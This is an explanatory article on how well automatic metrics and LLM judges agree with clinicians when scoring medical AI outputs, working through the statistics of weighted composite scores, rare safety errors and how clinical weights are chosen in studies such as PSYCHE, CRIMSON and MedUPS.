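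Ten metrics compared the same diagnoses with those in the notes' plan sections, which ChatGPT had not seen. The highest Spearman correlation with the human ratings was 0.185, from a version of BERTScore that uses SapBERT, a language model trained on a large database of medical terms. ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, reached 0.113. Four metrics had negative correlations, as low as −0.176.

The published 95% interval for the best correlation is 0.180 to 0.189, which is far too narrow for a sample of 186 notes. Fisher's formula gives about 0.04 to 0.32. Under either interval, the correlation is too weak for any of the ten metrics to have replaced the reviewers.

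Part of the reason is that the metrics and the reviewers' ratings measured different things. If the plan says "sepsis" and ChatGPT writes "sepsis from influenza pneumonia", a reviewer can give credit for the extra detail, but the extra words lower the ROUGE-L score. A plausible diagnosis that the plan does not mention also scores badly on the metrics.

The design also made a high correlation harder to reach. All the diagnoses came from one system, so differences between good and bad systems could not raise the pooled correlation. The quality ratings were close together, with half between 0.55 and 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The four PSYCHE chatbots, by contrast, had instructions that Lee and colleagues expected to produce different scores.

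### LLM judges since then

The largest change since 2024 is that many researchers now ask a language model to apply a clinical rubric instead of measuring similarity to a reference text. *Beyond the Individual* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to score SOAP notes written by AI systems. To check its scores, licensed physicians rated 150 notes from each of two collections of cases. Each set of 150 contained three language models' notes on the same 50 cases.

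The judge's scores followed the physicians' most closely on the quality of the clinical reasoning (Pearson correlations of 0.862 and 0.840 in the two collections) and least closely on readability (0.664 and 0.625). That is encouraging, because reasoning matters more to patients than readability does.

These correlations are much higher than those from 2024, but better metrics are only part of the explanation. Chen and colleagues had the physicians use the judge's rubric, pooled three models and rated whole notes instead of short lists of diagnoses. Each of these changes could affect the correlation. The comparison by Sharma and colleagues is better evidence of progress, because GREEN, which uses a trained language model, clearly beat the older text measures on the same reports.

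*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* reviewed 134 studies published between January 2023 and February 2026. It compares 13 of them on the correlation between LLM judges and experts, which ten measured with Pearson's coefficient and three with Spearman's. The correlations range from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. The highest is for one part of a five-part rubric for psychosocial safety. Low values are most common for counselling and for ratings of clinical text on several qualities at once. For example, GPT-4o's correlation with experts was 0.48 for counselling replies in Chinese.

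The median is a rough summary of published results and does not predict how well a new judge will perform. The review does not combine the results into one estimate because the tasks, models, rubrics and expert standards differ too much. Few of its studies concern structured outputs. Of the 28 on clinical language processing, two involved extracting structured data, two relations between medical concepts, and one linking terms to standard concepts. In the review, LLM judges of clinical summaries sometimes correlated less well with experts than BERTScore did.

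How agreement is defined can matter as much as which judge is used. In one study in the review, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. The first standard is much easier to meet because, when three experts give three different labels, matching any one of them counts as agreement.

Small changes to the material can also reduce a judge's agreement with humans. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts with a kappa of 0.78 against human annotators, which fell to 0.24 when the researchers altered the concepts. A judge that does well on ordinary outputs may therefore do badly on the unusual ones that most need checking.

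### Current judge models

Most of the models used as judges in the review are now old. GPT-4o, the most common, appeared in 34 of the 134 studies. In *When Should a Virtual Patient Ask?*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four models that were current in November 2026. They built a simulated patient that asks its own questions, and 40 nursing students each had one conversation with it. Three nursing experts rated every conversation from 1 to 5 on six criteria, such as whether the patient's questions were relevant and came at natural moments. Each model then rated the same conversations on the same criteria.

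The table shows the results for overall quality, which the experts rated at 4.042 on average.

| Judge | Spearman correlation with the experts' average | Judge's average score | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.793 | 3.175 | 0.867 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.752 | 4.325 | 0.517 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.633 | 4.350 | 0.892 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.625 | 4.425 | 0.867 |

Claude and Gemini had the same mean absolute error, 0.867 points, but made different kinds of mistake. Claude's average score was also 0.867 points below the experts', so it never rated a conversation above the experts' average for that conversation. Its scores were too strict but put the conversations in roughly the right order, so adding a constant to all of them would correct much of the error. Gemini's average score was only 0.383 points too high, so most of its error came from rating individual conversations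 much too high or too low, and subtracting a constant would help far less.

With 40 conversations, the confidence intervals are about 0.64 to 0.89 for Claude's correlation and 0.39 to 0.78 for Gemini's. Choosing between the judges would require a paired comparison, which the study does not include. Correlations also varied by criterion, from 0.364 for DeepSeek's ratings of whether the patient stopped repeating a question after getting a good answer, to 0.796 for Claude's ratings of the timing of questions.

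The simulated patient ran on an OpenAI model, so Cai and colleagues included judges from other companies in case OpenAI's judge favoured it. OpenAI's judge showed no clear sign of doing so, since the Gemini and DeepSeek judges gave slightly higher average scores for overall quality.

The judges rated a patient's behaviour in conversation, not the correctness of a form, list or graph, so none of this tests the scoring of structured records. A judge could do well here and still miss a wrong value in a single field, because a general impression of a conversation depends less on any one detail.

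### Comparing the studies

| Study | Output | Standard | Sample | Statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croxford and colleagues, 2024 | Lists of diagnoses | Ratings by physicians and other medical professionals | 186 notes, one system | Spearman | −0.18 to 0.19 for ten metrics |
| Lee and colleagues | Psychiatric records | One psychiatrist with nearly the same rubric | 20 interviews, four chatbots | r | 0.85 |
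| Lee and colleagues | The same 20 interviews | The same psychiatrist with an interview-quality scale | 20 interviews, four chatbots | r | 0.64 |
| Sharma and colleagues | Chest CT reports | Two reviewers | 175 disputed reports, seven systems | Spearman | GREEN 0.70, RadGraph F1 0.53, text measures 0.26 to 0.35, CRG negative |
| Chen and colleagues | SOAP notes | Physicians with the judge's rubric | Two sets of 150 notes, three systems | Pearson | 0.63 to 0.86 |
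| *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* | Mostly free text | Various experts | 13 studies | Pearson or Spearman | 0.40 to 0.94, median 0.69 |
| Cai and colleagues | A simulated patient's behaviour | Average of three nursing experts | 40 conversations, one system | Spearman | 0.63 to 0.79 for four judges |

Comparisons within a row are much safer than comparisons between rows. GREEN and RadGraph F1 were tested on the same reports with the same reviewers, so the gap between 0.70 and 0.53 is useful for comparing them. The gap between PSYCHE's 0.85 and GREEN's 0.70 is not, because the PSYCHE study used chatbots that were likely to differ and the GREEN study used reports that were hard to score. GREEN might have reached 0.85 on an easier set, and the PSYCHE score might have fallen well below 0.70 on 20 records from a single chatbot.

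Measured agreement depends on the standard used for comparison. The two PSYCHE rows have the same interviews, psychiatrist and automatic scores, but the correlation was 0.85 with the shared rubric and 0.64 with the separate scale. A developer who reports only the shared-rubric result leaves out the more demanding test.

Both PSYCHE correlations also use total scores, although the psychiatrist scored each of the 25 elements separately. Totals can correlate highly even when some elements match poorly, so readers cannot tell whether the automatic score followed the psychiatrist as closely on suicidal ideation as on family history.

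## Why can correlation fall when a few elements carry most of the weight?

When a few elements carry most of the weight in a composite score, the correlation between the metric's totals and the clinician's totals depends mainly on how well the metric scores those elements. If it scores them less well than the others, the correlation falls as their weight rises. The correlation often falls further because random errors cancel less when fewer elements count, and because serious safety errors can be so rare that one or two records decide the result.

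### The correlation of two weighted totals

Suppose a metric and a clinician each give a record two scores, one for safety and one for everything else. Both then multiply the safety score by a weight w and add the other score:

total = w × safety score + other score

A correlation is the covariance of two quantities divided by the product of their standard deviations. To find the covariance of two totals, we pair each part of one with each part of the other, multiply each pair's covariance by both weights, and add the results. With two parts on each side there are four pairs:

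covariance of the totals = w² × cov(metric safety, clinician safety) + w × cov(metric safety, clinician other) + w × cov(metric other, clinician safety) + cov(metric other, clinician other)

The variance of each total follows from the same rule, because a variance is a quantity's covariance with itself:

variance of a total = w² × var(safety) + 2w × cov(safety, other) + var(other)

The documentation for *composite_r_matrix*, a function in the statistics package psychmeta, gives the general formula for any number of elements and any two sets of weights. The formula uses correlations between the elements, which is enough if every element has the same variance. If the variances differ, covariances must replace the correlations.

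To put numbers in, let every score have a variance of 1, so that covariances and correlations are equal. The metric and the clinician correlate at 0.5 on safety and 0.9 on everything else, and every other pair of scores correlates at 0.3. The correlation of the totals is then:

r = (0.5w² + 0.6w + 0.9) ÷ (w² + 0.6w + 1)

At a safety weight (w) of 1, r is 2.0 ÷ 2.6, or 0.77. At a weight of 10, it is 56.9 ÷ 107, or 0.53. As w grows, the w² terms dominate and r approaches 0.5w² ÷ w², or 0.5, which is the correlation on safety alone. The correlation falls because the part the metric scores badly now makes up nearly all of the total, even though the metric scores each part as well as before.

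A heavier safety weight can also raise the correlation. If we swap the two figures, so that metric and clinician scores correlate at 0.9 on safety and 0.5 on the rest, r rises from 0.77 at a weight of 1 to 0.90 at a weight of 10.

Real metrics match human scores better on some groups of criteria than on others. *HelpBench* (2026), a test of chatbots' advice on privacy, safety and security, compared an automatic rater with human scores. The correlation was 0.85 overall, 0.96 on factual criteria and 0.78 on criteria for how the chatbot delivered the advice. The overall figure would therefore move towards 0.96 if the factual criteria carried more weight, or towards 0.78 if delivery did. All three figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers kept revising the rater's prompt until its correlation with the human scores stopped improving.

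### Changing only the metric's weights

In the example so far, the clinician's total changes along with the metric's. A developer could instead leave the clinician's weights at 1 and change only the metric's. The covariance of the totals becomes 0.8w + 1.2, the variance of the clinician's total stays at 2.6, and the correlation is:

r = (0.8w + 1.2) ÷ √(2.6 × (w² + 0.6w + 1))

| Safety weight | Both totals reweighted | Only the metric reweighted |
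|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Very large | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The columns look similar at high weights, but the standard of comparison in the middle column changes from row to row. The correlation in the first row is 0.90 because safety has been removed from both the clinician's judgement and the metric, leaving only the easier part to compare.

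In the right-hand column, the standard stays the same. A metric that ignores safety has a correlation of 0.74 there, slightly lower than a metric that gives safety the clinician's own weight of 1 (0.77), but higher than one that gives it a weight of 2 or more. The correlation is highest at a safety weight of about 0.46, even though the clinician weights safety and everything else equally, because the metric scores safety less accurately than everything else. The weight that maximises the correlation therefore depends on both how accurately the metric scores an element and how much the clinician cares about it.

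### Nominal and effective weight

An element's nominal weight is the number that multiplies its score. Its effective weight is the share of the composite's variation that it produces, and the two weights can differ greatly. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, trace the idea to Stanley and Wang's 1968 work in psychometrics. The effective weight is the covariance between the element's weighted score and the composite, divided by the composite's variance.

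The next table shows invented results for 20 psychiatric records on four elements of the PSYCHE rubric, using their published weights. Each answer is right or wrong, and the elements are uncorrelated. If a share p of an element's answers is right, the variance of its score is p × (1 − p). Multiplying a score by a weight multiplies its variance by the square of that weight.

| Element | Weight | Records correct | Variance | Weight² × variance | Nominal share | Effective weight |
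|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homicide risk | 5 | 20 of 20 | 0 | 0 | 38% | 0% |
| Suicidal plan | 5 | 19 of 20 | 0.0475 | 1.19 | 38% | 49% |
| Social judgement | 2 | 10 of 20 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 15% | 41% |
| Symptom length | 1 | 10 of 20 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 8% | 10% |

Homicide risk has 38% of the nominal weight but doesn't affect the ranking, because it is correct in every record. Suicidal plan has the same nominal weight and produces about half of the variation, all of it from the one record where it is wrong.

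An element's contribution to the variance of a weighted score depends on the square of its weight. An element with weight 5 therefore contributes 25 times as much variance as one with weight 1, if their scores vary equally and neither correlates with the other elements. Beauducel and Kock (2026), in *Purely analytic composites*, simulated five elements, three with weight 1 and two with weight 2. When the correlations between the elements were nearly equal, each heavier element shared about four times as much variance with the composite as each lighter one. This ratio did not hold when the correlations differed widely.

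Correlations between elements matter more as a form gets longer. According to lecture notes from the Personality Project, the variance of a sum of n items consists of n variances and n × (n − 1) covariances. For 25 elements, that is 25 variances and 600 covariances.

Paruolo and colleagues illustrate both effects with a dean who weights publications, teaching and administrative work equally. If publication scores have seven times the variance of each of the other two and the three are uncorrelated, publications have an effective weight of 78%. If all three have the same variance but teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, the effective weight of publications drops to 23% and the other two have 39% each.

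Paruolo and colleagues examined six real indices, including two university league tables, and found that the nominal weights hardly ever matched the variables' measured influence. They used a measure of influence other than the effective weight, partly because an effective weight can be negative, which makes it awkward to read as a share. In a clinical form, an element's effective weight would be negative if the records with the best totals tended to do worse on that element.

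The more serious problem for validation is that a metric and a clinician can use the same nominal weights but have different effective weights. In the PSYCHE study, for example, the psychiatrist required the chatbot to have properly assessed a suicidal plan or attempt, but the metric did not. Suppose all 20 records correctly state that the patient has a plan, but in five of them the chatbot guessed. The metric gives every record full marks for this element, so the element's effective weight in the metric's total is 0%. The psychiatrist marks 15 records right and five wrong. With the other three elements as in the table, the suicidal plan produces 79% of the variation in the psychiatrist's total.

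### Losing the benefit of averaging

A total of many elements is usually more reliable than any one of them, because some random errors raise it and others lower it. Heavy weights on a few elements undo part of this. Statisticians measure the loss with an effective number:

effective number = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

The formula comes from survey research, where people in a sample often have unequal weights. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) derives it as the number of equally weighted observations whose average would have the same variance as the weighted average. If the elements' errors are independent and each has variance v, the error variance of a weighted average is v × (sum of squared weights) ÷ (sum of weights)², which is v divided by the effective number.

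With 24 elements of equal weight, the effective number is 24² ÷ 24, or 24. If five elements have weight 10 and the other nineteen have weight 1, the weights add up to 69 and their squares to 519, so the effective number is 69² ÷ 519, or about 9. The errors on this form therefore cancel only about as well as they would across nine equally weighted elements.

The effective number depends only on the ratios between weights. Doubling every weight doesn't change it, because the numerator and the denominator both grow fourfold. *Logistic Regression Equivalent Weights for Survey Inference* (2026) makes the same point about survey weights. As the heavy weights grow relative to the others, the effective number approaches the number of heavy elements, which is 5 for five safety elements. *MDRefine* (2024) describes this limit for weighted molecular simulations.

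Concentrating the weight on a few elements averages out less of the error, which can lower the correlation even when the metric scores every element equally well. Suppose the metric and the clinician each score 25 elements, and each score is the record's overall quality, with variance 1, plus an independent error with variance 4. Their scores then correlate at 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.20, on any single element, and their weighted totals correlate at 1 ÷ (1 + 4 ÷ effective number of elements).

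| Weights of five safety elements and twenty others | Effective number | Correlation of the totals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 25 | 0.86 |
| 10 and 1 | 9.4 | 0.70 |
| Safety elements only | 5 | 0.56 |

As before, the total approaches the safety group's own correlation. This time that correlation is lower simply because the group is small.

Exams have the same problem. *Nominal Weights in Multivariate Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2016) works through a test with 100 multiple-choice questions and four free-response questions, using figures that resemble real ones. The free-response part accounts for 40% of the possible points. It contributes about 42% of the variance in students' true totals, close to its intended weight, but about 68% of the error variance, because errors average out less over four questions than over 100.

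The effective number is only a rough guide for clinical forms, because errors on safety elements are rarely independent. A chatbot that never brings up suicide may get ideation, plan and attempt wrong together. Those three elements then behave more like one, and the loss is larger than the formula gives.

### When safety errors are rare

Most records in a test may contain no serious safety error, so an element's correlation can depend on very few cases. Suppose a metric and a clinician each flag two of 20 records for a dangerous mistake. The correlation between two yes-or-no ratings, called phi, is the covariance of the flags divided by the product of their standard deviations. Each rater flags 10% of the records, so each variance is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09, and the formula becomes:

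phi = (share of records that both flag − 0.1 × 0.1) ÷ 0.09

If both flags coincide, phi is (0.10 − 0.01) ÷ 0.09, or 1. Moving one flag to another record, so that only one coincides, lowers phi to (0.05 − 0.01) ÷ 0.09, or 0.44. If neither coincides, phi is −0.01 ÷ 0.09, or −0.11.

A single mismatch lowers phi less when errors are more common or when there are more records. If each rater flags 10 of the 20 records and they agree on nine of them, phi is 0.80. If each rater flags 20 of 200 records and they agree on 19, phi is 0.94.

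A correlation of 0.44 from so few flags is also weak evidence that the metric works, because a metric that flagged two records at random would match exactly one of the clinician's flags about 19% of the time.

When an element has a large weight, this instability carries over to the total. In the next table, the score from the other elements has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the metric and the clinician correlate at 0.9 on that score. The flags are unrelated to it, and each flag deducts 1, 5 or 10 points from a record's total.

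| Flags that coincide | Records with the same verdict | Phi | Total, flag costs 1 | Total, flag costs 5 | Total, flag costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 0 | 80% | −0.11 | 0.82 | 0.20 | −0.01 |

When each flag deducts 1 point, the correlation of the totals stays between 0.82 and 0.91 wherever the flags fall. Raising the deduction to 10 points lets the correlation range from about zero to nearly perfect, depending on where four flags fall. A developer who gets 0.99 in such a study should not be much more confident than one who gets 0.49, because another 20 records could easily reverse the results.

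### PSYCHE's weight grid

Lee and colleagues tested how much their choice of weights mattered. They kept the weight for patient-reported history at 1, varied the weights for safety and behaviour from 1 to 10, and recalculated the correlation between the automatic score and the psychiatrist's score for the same 20 interviews. Fixing the history weight loses little, since only the ratios between weights matter, but the range they chose for the other two weights never gave history more weight than safety or behaviour.

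The study's text refers to 24 elements, but its published rubric lists 25: five for safety, ten for behaviour and ten for history. The figures below use 25. Using 24 would change the effective number in the last row only slightly, from 9.4 to about 9.2.

| Weights for safety, behaviour and history | Safety's share of the points | Effective number | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 8, 1 (highest correlation) | 5% | 13.8 | 0.9445 |
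| 5, 2, 1 (chosen weights) | 45% | 17.3 | 0.8486 |
| 10, 1, 1 (lowest correlation) | 71% | 9.4 | 0.7802 |

The loss of averaging cannot explain the whole pattern. The weights with the highest correlation concentrate the points on ten behaviour elements, so they have a lower effective number of elements than the chosen weights. More likely, the automatic score matched the psychiatrist better on behaviour than on safety, so the correlation fell as safety gained weight. The three correlations are consistent with this but do not prove it, since each total still contains all three groups. Publishing the correlation for each group separately would settle the question.

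The psychiatrist's stricter rule for suicidal plans and attempts may have contributed. At the chosen weights, the two scores differ by 10 points out of 55 when a chatbot correctly guesses both without asking. The difference is 20 points out of 70 at the weights with the lowest correlation, and 2 out of 95 at the weights with the highest. Lee and colleagues do not report how often chatbots guessed, but guessing correctly would have been easy because all the simulated patients had a plan and a past attempt.

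The high correlation at 1, 8 and 1 may also come partly from the gap between guided and basic chatbots. This gap can inflate a pooled correlation, and it may be especially wide on the behaviour elements.

### Two maps with different standards

The figures above come from the first of two heatmaps of these correlations, for which Lee and colleagues changed the weights in both scores together. The 0.94 and the 0.78 therefore compare the automatic score with two different versions of the psychiatrist's score. The psychiatrist never gave an overall rating that favoured behaviour eight to one; Lee and colleagues calculated that version by reweighting the same 25 element scores.

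For the second heatmap, Lee and colleagues kept the psychiatrist's weights at 5, 2 and 1 and varied only the metric's. Their chosen weights fell "within the optimal range", and they concluded that this validated the choice. But the argument is close to circular, because the psychiatrist's total already used those weights. If a metric matched a clinician perfectly on every element, the best weights for the metric would always be the clinician's own. If Lee and colleagues had fixed the psychiatrist's weights at 1, 8 and 1, the best region would probably have moved towards those values.

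The second map is still useful if a hospital has already chosen weights of 5, 2 and 1 for clinical reasons. It indicates how far the automatic score could depart from those weights and still reproduce the psychiatrist's total.

### How robust is the result?

From the first map, Lee and colleagues conclude that the arbitrary choice of weights "does not significantly impact the validity of the evaluation process". A modest version of this is right, since no weights in the range they tried made the correlation disappear, and 0.78 is still fairly high.

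The correlation still weakens substantially. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one score that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. This share falls from 89% at the best weights to 61% at the worst.

The sample is also too small to estimate either correlation precisely. If the 20 interviews were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 0.86 to 0.98 for the highest correlation and 0.52 to 0.91 for the lowest. In the worst case, if each chatbot's five runs count as one observation, the intervals widen to between −0.18 and above 0.99 for the highest and between −0.72 and above 0.99 for the lowest.

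A paired bootstrap would test the drop better than comparing these intervals does, but it would have to resample whole chatbots, and four are too few for that to work well.

Trying many combinations of weights does not make up for the small sample either, because every cell in the heatmap uses the same 20 records, psychiatrist and kind of patient. If one unusual interview raised the correlation, it probably did so in many cells. The grid tests how sensitive the correlation is to the weights, but testing whether it holds for other chatbots or patients would require new interviews.

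A high correlation across the grid also does not mean that the weights are interchangeable. A chatbot that gets all five safety elements wrong and everything else right earns 90 of 95 points, or 0.95, at weights of 1, 8 and 1. It earns 0.55 at 5, 2 and 1, and 0.29 at 10, 1 and 1. A hospital with a minimum score of 0.80 would accept this chatbot only under the first set of weights.

### Why the highest correlation cannot choose the weights

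In the PSYCHE grid, correlation was highest when suicide risk and the other safety elements had the lowest weight Lee and colleagues tried. That weight is at the edge of the grid, so an even lower one might have raised the correlation further. At these weights, getting the mood completely wrong loses 8 points, while getting all five safety elements wrong loses 5. Few psychiatrists would defend these weights as a statement of clinical priorities, and Lee and colleagues did not adopt them.

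A developer who chose weights to maximise the correlation would favour elements that the metric scores well and reduce the influence of those it scores badly, whether or not they matter to patients. If the new weights change both the metric's total and the clinician's, they also remove the clinician's opinion on the difficult elements from the comparison. The metric's correlation with the psychiatrist then rises even though the metric has not improved at detecting suicide risk.

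*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) advises against choosing weights after seeing how models perform. It also recommends reporting safety-critical errors separately, so that a high composite score cannot hide one.

Weighting criteria by importance can still work better than weighting them equally. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a chatbot answer that names the wrong capital of France scores higher than a correct one because it adds a heading and a friendly closing. With equal weights, those two minor criteria together outweigh the essential one. Across six sets of paired answers with known preferences, importance-based weights picked the preferred answer more often than equal weights did.

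That result need not conflict with the PSYCHE grid, where more weight on the most important elements went with a lower correlation, because the two studies used different standards. Yang, Pan and colleagues compared their scores with preferences between whole answers, which stayed the same whatever weights they tried, so a better match is some evidence that the weights reflect what people value. Lee and colleagues compared two totals built from the same elements, so their correlations mostly measure how well the program reproduced the psychiatrist's element scores.

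A comparable test for psychiatric records would ask psychiatrists which of two records they would rather rely on, without giving them any weights. The weights that best fit their choices would still favour the elements that the program scores accurately. In the earlier example, the best safety weight was 0.46 for a clinician who valued both parts equally. If the correlation drops when safety gets the weight that clinicians think it deserves, the metric scores safety poorly, and lowering the weight would make that harder to see.

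## How should clinical weights be chosen?

Clinicians should set the weights before anyone sees the scores, and the most dangerous errors need a separate rule. Fitting weights to expert ratings can produce scores that follow those ratings very closely, but weights chosen to maximise a correlation favour the elements that the metric scores accurately. Equal weights are a useful baseline, because an elaborate scheme often ranks outputs in almost the same order.

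### Weights set by developers

Many developers choose weights themselves, and some never test them. In *MedUPS*, Ben Shoham, Perets and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict the next step in unusual medical cases, such as which test to order. An LLM judge graded each answer from 0 to 2 on each of four criteria, and the weighted sum of the grades was the training reward. Correctness had a weight of 3, support from the patient's record 2, and specificity and completeness 1 each, for a maximum of 14 points.

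Correctness has the largest weight, but a wrong answer can still score as high as a correct one. An answer with the wrong test, but the right level of detail and no invented patient information, gets 2 points for specificity and 4 for support, or 6 of 14. A correct answer that fails the other three criteria also gets 6. Doubling the weight for correctness would raise the correct answer's score to 12 of 20 and leave the wrong answer's at 6.

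Ben Shoham and colleagues chose the weights in advance and acknowledge that they did not vary them and do not know how much the trained models depend on them. Training raised their largest model's accuracy on new cases from 55.2% to 66.7%, as scored by a separate yes-or-no judge, but other weights might have worked as well or better.

Trying several weights takes little effort and shows readers how the weight affects the results. In *LLMStructBench*, Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026) tested how well language models turn everyday emails into structured records. Their total score combines accuracy on individual fields with a measure of how many records are completely correct, and they tried weights from 0.3 to 0.7 for the second part. Below 0.4, models that failed to produce a usable record still ranked in the middle, and above 0.6, the differences between good and excellent field accuracy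 hardly showed. They chose 0.5 based on practitioners' feedback and their own idea of a sensible ranking, so the choice is not evidence that 0.5 matches what users value.

### Grading errors by severity

A free-text radiology report has no fixed fields to weight, so the weight has to depend on the finding. In *CRIMSON*, Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026) worked with cardiothoracic radiologists to define four severity levels for chest X-ray findings. The language model GPT-5.2 lists the abnormal findings in the generated report and the reference report, and assigns each finding a level.

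| Level | Example | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Tension pneumothorax, trapped air that compresses the heart and lungs | 1 |
| Needs action, not urgent | Lung nodule | 0.5 |
| Needs no action | Extra rib in the neck | 0.25 |
| Expected or benign | Wear in the spine | 0 |

The level also depends on the patient's age and the reason for the scan. Calcium in the aorta has a weight of 0 in a 75-year-old but may have a weight of 0.5 in a 25-year-old. CRIMSON ignores normal findings, so a long list of them can't raise the score as it can with GREEN.

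A correctly reported finding earns its full weight. If some details are wrong, it earns:

credit = weight × weight ÷ (weight + 0.5 × number of significant errors in detail)

The score is the total credit minus the weight of any false findings, divided by the total weight of the findings in the reference. A report that calls an abnormal scan normal therefore gets 0. If the result is negative, another formula keeps it above −1.

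Suppose the reference describes a tension pneumothorax and a nodule, with a total weight of 1.5.

| Generated report | CRIMSON score |
|---|---|
| Puts the nodule on the wrong side | 0.83 |
| Puts the pneumothorax on the wrong side | 0.78 |
| Misses the nodule | 0.67 |
| Misses the pneumothorax | 0.33 |

GREEN would give all four reports 0.50 if it counted each mistake as one significant error. CRIMSON's ranking is mostly better, but its score for the second row is questionable. A doctor who acted on that report might treat the wrong lung, yet it scores higher than a report that misses a nodule. Baharoon and colleagues give partial credit because a detected finding still draws the radiologist's attention to the problem. That makes sense if a radiologist checks every report, but much less sense if nobody does.

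They tested CRIMSON in three ways. The first test used 50 cases, each with four candidate reports, and each report was chosen to score well on a different older metric. Six radiologists had counted the clinically significant errors in these reports. The table gives Kendall's tau between the radiologists' counts and three automatic counts.

| Older metric used to choose the reports | GREEN's error count | CRIMSON's error count | CRIMSON's severity-weighted errors |
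|---|---|---|---|
| CheXbert | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| BERTScore | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| RadGraph | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| BLEU | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

Severity weights raised CRIMSON's tau in every row, by 0.04 to 0.08. The weighted errors had the highest tau in three of the four rows, and GREEN's plain count was slightly better in the fourth. The weighted errors also had the highest or joint-highest Pearson's r in every row, at 0.86 to 0.91. The gains in tau are small for 50 cases, since the 95% intervals for the weighted errors are 0.16 to 0.19 wide.

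The radiologists' count is also a limited test of the weights, because every significant error adds the same amount to it. A metric can match the count better by ignoring trivial errors, but this doesn't test whether a missed pneumothorax should carry twice the weight of a missed nodule.

For the second test, Baharoon and colleagues wrote 30 short cases, and three cardiothoracic radiologists agreed on the right order of the candidate reports in each. CRIMSON got all 30 right, GREEN got 10, and no other metric got more than 8. Because several groups of cases test principles that CRIMSON was built on, such as taking the patient's age into account, the result is good evidence that its rules work as intended but weaker evidence that they are the right rules.

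The third test is more informative about priorities because the radiologists decided for themselves how much each error mattered. Three radiologists rated the overall quality of two candidate reports for each of 100 cases on a scale of 1 to 5. Differences between the paired reports' CRIMSON scores followed differences in their ratings more closely than any other metric's did, and almost as closely as the radiologists' ratings followed each other's. Running CRIMSON with equal weights on the same 100 pairs would show how much of this agreement comes from the severity levels.

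Good weights also need accurate severity labels. When GPT-5.2 and a radiologist found the same kind of error, they gave it the same severity 75% to 82% of the time, depending on the radiologist. Most disagreements were by only one level, but a one-level difference halves or doubles an error's weight, or removes it altogether.

### Weights agreed by a panel

A panel can set weights by agreement among clinicians instead of relying on one developer's opinion. In *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a committee of seven senior clinicians, three medical informatics experts and two language-model specialists agreed on 30 criteria for judging medical advice. Over three rounds, the committee screened the criteria, weighted them, and confirmed the final list. Seventeen criteria concern safety, such as fatal drug interactions, and 13 concern effectiveness,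 such as considering alternative diagnoses. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 5, based on its clinical risk and its effect on decisions.

Six language models then answered 2,069 questions, and each answer carried its criterion's weight. A criterion's share of the total therefore depends as much on its number of questions as on its weight. A criterion with 100 questions and a weight of 1 has the same share as one with 20 questions and a weight of 5.

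Panel weights directly reflect clinical priorities, whether or not the metric scores the important elements well. Their main weakness is that consensus hides disagreement. If half of a panel wants a weight of 2 and the other half wants 4, the agreed weight of 3 matches no member's view. Publishing the individual votes would give later users a range of weights to test. The panel's membership also matters, as this committee's clinicians came from seven specialties but the questions covered 26 departments.

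Wang and colleagues compared their LLM judge with oncologists on whether answers met each of 411 criteria. This tested the element scores but not the weights.

MedGPT, a model from the company that employs the first author, had the highest total. Almost any weights would have put it on top, because it came first or tied for first on 29 of the 30 criteria. The conflict of interest is therefore a bigger concern for the choice of questions and reference answers than for the weights. Weights could matter more for second place, because DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than OpenAI's o3 on 20 criteria, lower on nine, and the same on one.

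### Weights fitted to expert ratings

Developers can also ask experts to score whole outputs, then use a statistical method to find the weights that best reproduce those scores. Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *A multicenter benchmark and clinically structured metric for coronary CTA report generation* for reports on CT scans of the arteries that supply the heart. These reports describe plaque (a deposit in the artery wall) and stenosis (a narrowing of the artery). A program picks out clinical terms by fixed rules and sorts them into three levels.

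| Level | What the metric compares |
|---|---|
| Patient | The dominant artery, overall calcification, and the worst stenosis anywhere |
| Vessel | The worst stenosis and the types of plaque in each of four main arteries |
| Segment | Each plaque or stenosis in one of 18 segments, with its type or severity |

Radiologists differ in how much detail they write. Ye and colleagues collected 818 reference reports from four hospitals, and 72% of them named segments while the rest named only vessels. The metric therefore compares two reports at the finest level of detail they share. Suppose the reference mentions a moderate stenosis in one artery, and the generated report places a moderate stenosis in that artery's middle segment. The metric takes the worst segment as the value for the whole artery, compares the reports at vessel level, and finds a match.

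This rule stops a generated report from losing points for being more detailed than the reference. But the report also loses no points for being less detailed, for example when it names only arteries and the reference names segments. Ye and colleagues therefore recommend reading the score together with the level of comparison.

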